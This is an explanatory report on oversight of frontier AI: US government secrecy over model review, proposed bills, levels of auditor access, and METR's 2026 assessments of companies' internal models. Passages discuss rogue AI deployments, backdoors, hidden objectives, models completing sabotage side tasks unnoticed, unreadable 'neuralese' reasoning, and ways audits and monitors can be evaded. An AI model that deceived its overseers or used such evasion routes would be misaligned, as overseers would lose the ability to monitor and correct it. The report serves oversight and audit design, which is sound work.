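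Big companies have reason to worry about unequal treatment too. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy's lawyers. Anthropic had to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted, and OpenAI agreed without any public order.

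After that, a company might not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies that limit how customers may use their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so its account is not neutral. But if officials are treating everyone fairly, secrecy also prevents them from showing it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the coalition's letter, said the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret, as Nolan reported.

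Publishing the rules wouldn't be enough to show whether officials apply them fairly. Suppose officials return one company's model after six days and keep a competitor's for 30. The second model might be more dangerous, or its developer might have fallen out with the White House. To tell which, someone outside the administration would need to compare both decisions with the rules. A congressional committee or an inspector general could do this with the classified results, while the public learned how many reviews there were, how long they took and how many companies asked officials to reconsider.

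### What the federal testing centre sees and publishes

The Commerce Department already had an office for testing frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June it was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies work with it to test models before release, so its staff can see abilities that the public hasn't yet encountered. According to Gizmodo, it also used to tell the public what it found.

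In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the centre had received an order to stop publishing. According to Gizmodo's summary, the order came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify withholding the details of a dangerous result, but a ban on all findings would also cover harmless ones, such as a general account of how well a type of safeguard works. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

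The centre's place in the new system is unclear. Under Trump's order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in designing the framework. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

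The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). According to the same story, the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

A closer connection has practical advantages. If testers discover on a Friday that a model can attack hospital networks, the people who coordinate the country's cyber defences should hear about it that day. The centre was also never fully independent of the president, because the Commerce Secretary works for him.

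But an informal arrangement makes it harder to find out who received a result, or who asked the testers to change it. Kratsios and Cairncross run two of the offices that Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. If CAISSI's staff answer to them, the same small group could help write the rules, receive the test results, choose who gets early access and refuse requests for the records. When only the government may read something, the public needs at least one reader who can disagree with the others without losing their job. An inspector general or a tester who reports separately to Congress could do that without publishing classified results.

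### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the framework with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how closely the government would be involved.

| Proposal | Form in December 2026 | Main difference |
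|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI draft would bring officials closest to internal lab records, and evaluators inside a company could notice a problem long before the company had a finished model to submit. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Under the MONITOR Act, secret criteria would do more harm than they do now, because a company that failed to meet them couldn't release its model.

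A statute is public, so under any of the three, companies and voters would at least know what powers the government had. But a regulator can still keep its standards or findings secret unless Congress requires it to publish them. Trahan has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. CAISSI is in a civilian department, but it still stopped publishing, and its staff still had to answer to the White House. A new regulator in the same department could have the same problems unless the law protected its leader from dismissal and set out what it must publish.

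## How much access auditors need

A law that puts evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI draft would, still has to specify what they may see. An evaluator could get only a desk and a chat window, or could also get the training logs and the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved. Researchers have tried for several years to define levels of access, so that companies, auditors and regulators can agree on what the term means.

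### Early descriptions of access

In December 2024 Kembery and colleagues split the question of access into who gets it, which part of the model they get, and what they may do with it. Staff, governments, trusted auditors, researchers or the public could each get access to parts such as the weights, the outputs and the training data. For example, a company could let a university fine-tune a model without letting it inspect the weights. Kembery and colleagues criticised the common picture of a single scale from closed to open, partly because someone with access to one part of a model can sometimes work out another. They also acknowledged that there was little evidence on which combinations were useful or dangerous.

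*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and drew on interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models built by their own organisation, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access often decided which projects they took on. Researchers evaluated models mostly by asking them questions, but they needed to inspect and alter a model's internals for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside.

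Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface that would give trusted outsiders the minimum access their project needed. Counting papers is a poor way to find that minimum because academics can't publish experiments they lacked the access to run. The interviews are better evidence, but there were only 12.

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but can't see the computation in between. White-box access lets the auditor see that computation. The auditor can read and change the model's activations, see its gradients (the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight), and train the model towards a goal the auditor chooses. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include some of the activations, or the probability the model gave each possible next word.

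Black-box tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model writes a working attack on a power company's network, the auditor doesn't need to look inside it to know that it can. But if a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An auditor who can read the probability the model assigns to each word could multiply them to calculate how likely that answer is, without waiting for it to appear.

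Grey-box access may also let auditors fine-tune the model on their own examples. If a model that failed a biology test passes it after training on a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already, although the auditor has to rule out that the examples taught it. With white-box access, auditors can find problems they wouldn't think to ask about, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

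Deeper access also brings more security risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that even a black-box auditor could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack. Output probabilities can reveal details of the architecture, and activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct some of the weights. But even a white-box auditor can work through an interface, so the weights can stay on the company's servers.

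Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" access aren't standardised. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box in its glossary. A company that advertises "grey-box access" should therefore list what the auditor could do.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information, and time as three separate things an evaluator needs. The information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the company's own tests, and its safety measures. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. For its own tests, for example, it might confirm only whether the results conflict with the evaluator's, describe its methods and sample sizes, or provide full reports and transcripts.

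Separating the kinds of access makes it harder for a company to present generous access of one kind as generous access overall. An evaluator with three days of white-box access and no documents might learn less than one with a month of black-box access and the company's transcripts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside groups that evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

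The taxonomy combines these elements into three access levels:

- AL1 provides black-box access and basic information, which might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed description of the company's tests. It is meant for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days.

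Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed model. They also match the levels to three standards in the Code, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. Their description of AL1 is inconsistent, because they say evaluators at this level would have too little time to design their own tests, yet they set the same minimum of 20 business days as at AL2.

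### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident outsiders can be in an auditor's conclusions about a whole company. Each level combines access with time, methods and rules on independence. The researchers also estimate costs, but call the estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
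|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment |
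| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The auditor's wording should reflect the level of the audit. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, it might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

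The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost about 1.3% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, so a shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Some assessments already cover more than a single public model, including METR's 2026 review of four companies' internal models and records. But AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies, governments and philanthropists soon invested heavily in the methods.

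An audit must also meet conditions unrelated to access. The auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, and lead auditors shouldn't directly own shares in the company. A conclusion should lapse once the company materially changes what the auditor examined. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Companies and evaluators were in dispute in 2026 over what auditors may publish. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for audits.

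### Can more data replace access?

A company that won't open its model might offer an auditor more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested when this would be an adequate substitute. They describe an auditor's resources as r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the depth of access (from outputs alone to every hidden layer), n is the number of queries or transcripts, and p is computing power. They measure computing power by the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that analyses the evidence.

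The probe h uses the evidence S from these resources to compute ψ̂ = h(S), an estimate of the property ψ that the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues know the true value of ψ, so they can score the estimate. They repeat this for many combinations of resources, and P(r) is the best score any of their probe designs achieves with resources r.

Combinations with the same P(r) lie on a level curve. If 1,000 queries without internal access work as well as 100 queries with it, both combinations are on the same curve, and the company could offer 900 more queries in place of access. If a curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't help.

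One task was to estimate the fairness gap of small classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no predictions. The gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for case x, a is its group, and E is the average. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least with larger probes. This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs, and the sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Using 25 times as many queries reduces that error to about a fifth.

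More queries did not make up for limited access in catching a cheating developer. In this simulation, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Probes given its raw score and all its hidden layers averaged about 0.69, which is still too low to rely on.

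The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, but each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

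The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training examples. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some models and kinds of lies they did no better than guessing. In the training examples, the models lied because their instructions told them to, so the probes may have learned to recognise traces of those instructions instead of the lies. In some cases, more access made the probes worse.

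These exchange rates are a poor guide to a real audit because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The level curves also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on test data, and a real auditor wouldn't have the correct answers. But it is plausible that the value of access depends on the claim being audited. This also explains an apparent disagreement with Charnock and colleagues, who think one kind of access generally can't replace another. Their example is a backdoor, and finding one is more like catching the cheating developer than measuring a fairness gap.

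### What internal auditors need to see

Many claims about a company's safety aren't about what happens inside a model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider the records that a company's internal auditors would need. These auditors check the company's own controls and report to its board. The paper divides their evidence into four types:

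- Structural information includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. It shows who is responsible and what the company intends, and is usually the least sensitive.
- Procedural information includes written procedures and system documentation. An auditor can use it to judge whether a safeguard would work if everyone followed the rules, but an attacker could use it to look for weaknesses.
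- Operational information includes interviews, incident records and observation of people at work. It shows whether staff follow the rules, and can reveal failures that the company would rather keep private.
- Technical information includes logs, code, test results and weights. It shows whether automated safeguards work, and is the most sensitive.

With only the first two types, an auditor can judge how well the company designed a safeguard but not whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures. An auditor who can't get the necessary evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gaps affect the conclusion.

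Internal auditors can work inside the company's security boundary, so the company can show them more with less risk of a leak. But if they are employees, outsiders may doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists when needed. General auditors would read policies and personnel records on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists would examine weights and security logs in a closed environment. Someone would still have to compare the two groups' findings, or the auditors might miss evidence in the logs that a policy wasn't being followed.

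### An example: human review of training code

Suppose a company's staff and AI agents made 6,000 changes to its training code in three months, and the company claims that "a person reviews every change to the training code". White-box access to the finished model wouldn't help an auditor check this, because the weights don't record who read the code. The auditor needs information about the company's work.

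| Evidence | What the auditor finds | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The claim appears in the company's safety framework | The company has made a public promise | Whether anyone keeps it, and what counts as a "change" or a "review" |
| Interviews | Eight of ten engineers call review routine; two say that urgent fixes sometimes skip it | Review is probably normal, with at least one exception | How common the exceptions are |
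| Logs | 5,880 changes have a person's recorded approval, and 120 do not | The company can't support its claim; the recorded rate is 98% | Whether reviewers read the code, and whether the log is complete |
| Live systems | The system blocks a harmless test change without approval, but one of 20 current training jobs uses code that isn't in the log | The normal route enforces approval, but some code takes another route | What happens on computers the auditor hasn't seen, or after the auditor leaves |

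The interviews can't provide a reliable count, but they are useful because the auditor can learn from them to look for urgent fixes in the logs. The written procedure would help define the terms, though an outsider would have to request it. For instance, it might exclude settings files from its definition of code, even though changing one could greatly alter a training run.

If the company shows the auditor only a sample of the log, the auditor will find it very hard to confirm that every change was approved. Suppose the auditor checks 300 random entries out of 6,000 and all of them have approvals. If 1% of all changes lacked approval, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting such a clean sample. The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of changes lacked approval, but that could still be nearly 60 changes. Having a program check all 6,000 entries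 would be better, because it would take seconds and nobody would need to read the code.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews were careful, so the auditor would also have to read some of the changes and question the reviewers. Those changes may contain algorithmic secrets.

With access to live systems, the auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the code in each training job with the fingerprint of the approved version. In the example, this reveals a job missing from the log. The difference might be harmless, such as an engineer's temporary experiment, so the auditor would need to ask about it before accusing the company of hiding anything.

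### Checking without taking information away

The simplest protection is a reading room on the company's premises. The auditor leaves their phone outside, reads documents or code on a company computer, and takes away only approved notes. This would suit a careful review of 50 code changes, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. An employee might have to supervise throughout. But the auditor can't easily use their own analysis tools there. They may also remember a valuable method, which is especially a concern if they later audit a competitor. Background checks, confidentiality agreements and splitting sensitive material between auditors reduce that risk but don't remove it.

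For tests on the model itself, a company can provide a secure computing environment, often called a clean room. Gomez and colleagues describe one with no outside network connection, clipboard, external drives or screen capture. The auditor can reach only approved systems, and the environment logs everything they do. The company can also limit the number of queries and close the account on an agreed date. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research read the hidden chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models.

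But if the company runs the clean room, its logs may reveal the auditor's tests, and the company could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want environments that also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. An independent party could reconcile the two aims by holding the logs and opening them only if someone suspects a leak.

One technical alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data private during a computation, even from the computer's owner. The company could load its model and the auditor could load the test questions without either seeing the other's material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties must be online at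 the same time. Companies may also lack staff with the time and experience to set up such protections.

The company could also run queries on the auditor's behalf and return only the answers, such as the number of code changes that lacked approval. The same approach works for some tests of a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on a model's activations without viewing them. A company could also let auditors ask a limited number of times whether a given passage is in its training data.

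Queries work well when the auditor knows exactly what to ask, but they are bad at turning up surprises, such as an odd comment that someone reading the code would notice. If the company limits the number of questions to protect its data, the auditor may be unable to follow up on a strange result.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help the auditor confirm that the company ran a query on the right records. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company would first commit to a fixed version of its log by giving the auditor a digital fingerprint of it, and could then prove that the count came from that version. But these proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at large scale, and they can't show that the log was complete when the company committed to it.

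For the claim about training code, the auditor could combine the methods. A program would check all 6,000 entries for approvals and choose 50 changes at random, and the auditor would read those 50 on site. The company would show less than 1% of the changes to one person. The auditor would still need to know that the log covered every computer used for training, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. They suggest accounting for all the company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as unexplained use. They also suggest paying employees who report something the auditors missed.

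## METR's 2026 review of four companies' internal models and records

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR, the nonprofit where Ajeya Cotra works, test their best internal models and ask about unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results and assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

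METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one model at its release, so it could include models the public hadn't seen and repeat the exercise on a schedule. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March.

### From questionnaire to public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also sent a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing inside the company. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The public report came out on 19 May. It is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies.

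| Stage | What METR did | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ran the best internal models and read their chains of thought | Identify which models those were |
| Questionnaire | Asked about abilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Choose the wording of its answers |
| Private report | Wrote a separate assessment for each company | Leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing |
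| Approval | Asked which non-public facts it could use | Redact facts or make them anonymous |
| Public report | Wrote the conclusions | Comment on a draft in the last week |

The companies had no right to veto the public report. METR sent them the draft only to notify them, though it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. This gave METR somewhat more independence than it had under earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

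The agreements let a company stop METR from reporting on it by withdrawing silently at any point before it had approved any of its non-public information for publication. METR's private reports came before that approval, so a company could presumably have read METR's assessment and then withdrawn. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether another took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

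### Redactions and working relationships

METR states at the top of the public report that, apart from the redactions the report notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This does not guarantee that nothing important is missing. METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these redactions.

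The missing details would therefore not have changed METR's conclusions, but they might still have mattered to someone making a different decision. For example, a regulator writing a rule about monitoring might need a description of one company's system that METR considered incidental.

METR also admits that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its work, though it stands by its conclusions. This dependence was one reason it offered the silent exit. METR challenged relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

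Leaving out weakly supported claims is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons between companies probably harms the public more. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or legislator would want to know whose were worst.

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access to their models. It takes no funding from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but donors can't give it access to an unreleased model. One reader of the executive summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for the pilot, since any of the four companies could have left without public consequences.

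### What the access made possible

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard for the companies to stop.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits its access for a finding that needed fewer caveats than its earlier projects did. The report is addressed to supporters, so METR had a reason to present the pilot favourably, but some of the evidence could hardly have come from public sources. For instance, the companies told METR about incidents they had not made public and about the architecture of their models.

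The architecture mattered because some architectures allow neuralese, the unreadable reasoning that AI 2040 warns about. All four companies told METR that they didn't use such architectures. METR concluded that none of their best models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them in its chain of thought. If so, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a good chance of catching a complicated plan. METR also tested how well models did on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing, so it wasn't relying only on the companies' word.

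METR had to rely more heavily on the companies' word about training. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could make a chain of thought look more trustworthy than it is. Cotra notes that multiple companies have reported training on chains of thought by accident, so a company can answer honestly and still be wrong about its own training.

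### The cost of asking narrow questions

Cotra complained that under these arrangements METR had to justify in advance why it needed each piece of information, which helped persuade her of the merits of total research transparency. She also writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to plan its argument about risk before it wrote the questionnaire, and that each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model used neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

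METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up to more senior people, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them. METR then received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". A friend of hers compared the process to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without seeing the blueprints.

Official answers have the advantage that the company has committed itself to them, so a false one would be more embarrassing than an engineer's careless remark. But a questionnaire works best for suspicions METR already has. An odd detail in an open-ended answer might have led METR to a better question.

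METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows how much a follow-up question can matter. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions about its models. It first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on their chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report.

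For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all of the evidence, which made it harder to interpret. During David Rein's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, he was the only person at METR who could know how the test was going, and he had to avoid revealing it even in meetings with his own manager.

Giving the companies the right to redact was probably worthwhile, because they would probably have shown METR less if it had been free to publish whatever it saw. A company risks little by describing its architecture to METR if it can redact the description later. Without that right, it might have refused to answer, and METR would have lost one of its better reasons for thinking that monitoring can work. This is a guess, since nobody has tried the same exercise both with and without the right to redact.

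The limits on questions are harder to justify. Once a company can redact the public report and METR restricts who sees the answers, open-ended questions add little risk that sensitive information will be published. They do add a risk that METR's staff will learn valuable training methods from four competitors. That concern is real, but companies could address it by letting a few people ask broad questions on site. They could also let a second group of cleared experts see the evidence before METR reached its conclusions, so that new interpretations came up before the report was nearly finished. Cotra especially favors embedded assessments, in which the assessor works inside the company.

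### METR's own tiers

Anyone who breaks into METR might obtain secrets from several companies at once. On 17 February, the day after the assessment period began, METR published a description of how it protects these secrets.

It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover funding, policy work, relationships with companies and access to models. Facts about unreleased models are at the most restricted end, and only the researchers directly involved may know what such a model can do, when METR is testing it or which company made it. METR's own methods and test tasks are available to more of its staff, and METR eventually publishes much of this work. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

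Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone present knows which model it means, and they say "the playful-panda lab" instead of naming the company. Researchers on other projects can't run the model or read its output. The team also works on a secret copy of METR's testing code, since changes to the usual copy could reveal what the team was testing.

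METR warns its staff that denying access to something can leak information. Suppose a journalist asks a METR researcher, for each of four companies, whether METR is testing an unreleased model. If the researcher truthfully says no about three and declines to comment on the fourth, the journalist can infer that METR is testing the fourth company's model. To protect that company, staff have to decline to comment every time, even about companies that have given METR nothing. Readers can draw the same kind of inference from a missing biology result.

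Anonymity has similar limits in a report on only four companies. If METR describes an incident without naming the company, each of the other three can rule itself out, which leaves at most three candidates, and fewer if one of them has publicly denied having such an incident.

METR also warns about more mundane leaks, such as meeting titles on the display outside a room, conversations heard through thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets by people with inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

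These rules also limit what METR's staff can say in public debate, where they may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Except in official communications, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. The people who know most about unreleased models are therefore less free than most others to correct mistaken claims about them.

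Attackers have already targeted METR. In an August security update, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information got out in either case. It treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

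### Reviews of Anthropic's unredacted reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments with access to material the public can't see. In two of them, it compared the full text of a report on sabotage with the redacted version. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In both cases, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

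METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the reasons Anthropic gave for removing it were right
- whether the redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

The 2025 report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the differences between models, because that information supported an important part of the argument. Anthropic added a short description of what it had shown METR. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but interviewed only one before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though an interview with one volunteer is weak evidence.

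METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would have added operational security as a reason for removing the public safety passage. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but only someone who had read the removed text could have made them. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines and California's law don't require companies to have anyone check their redactions this way.

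Comparing the two texts can't reveal what a company left out of both. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For example, the report described how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that those experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably worse. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such answers in its report.

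In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions this time, but the section under review relied heavily on unpublished evidence. The most important piece was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

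Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. During the later review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR had already read the unredacted sabotage report but still got this wrong, because the mistake was in Anthropic's summary of the survey, not in the redacted material.

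METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one assessing the original report and one assessing a revised version, and recommended that people read the first. This is useful because if a reviewer assesses only the corrected version, the public can't tell what was wrong before or whether the review improved anything.

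Anthropic could veto both 2026 reviews, although METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic made METR reword one minor point in the March review, about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor, and changed nothing in the May review. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review had never appeared. In the four-company pilot, a company had no veto but could drop out without the public knowing, which a company with something to hide might prefer.

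| Exercise | Published | Non-public evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotage report | October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist answers, one staff interview | Publication review; no changes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions and a veto; one point reworded |
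| Opus 4.6 and automated research | 8 May 2026 | Survey questions, internal monitoring results | Redactions and a veto; no changes |
| Four-company pilot | 19 May 2026 | Best internal models, questionnaire answers | Redactions and silent exit, but no veto |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Internal performance data, staffing and computing figures, about 15 interviews | Redactions, which METR could disclose |

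### Whether a second round has begun

In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. By early December it had not published a second report on the four companies, and its home page didn't mention one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026. Those dates match the study in the last row of the table, which looked at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic alone.

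That study was narrower than the pilot, but METR still saw a lot of information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

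The public can check much less of this than METR could. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since rivals would want evidence about how a company accelerates its research. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently.

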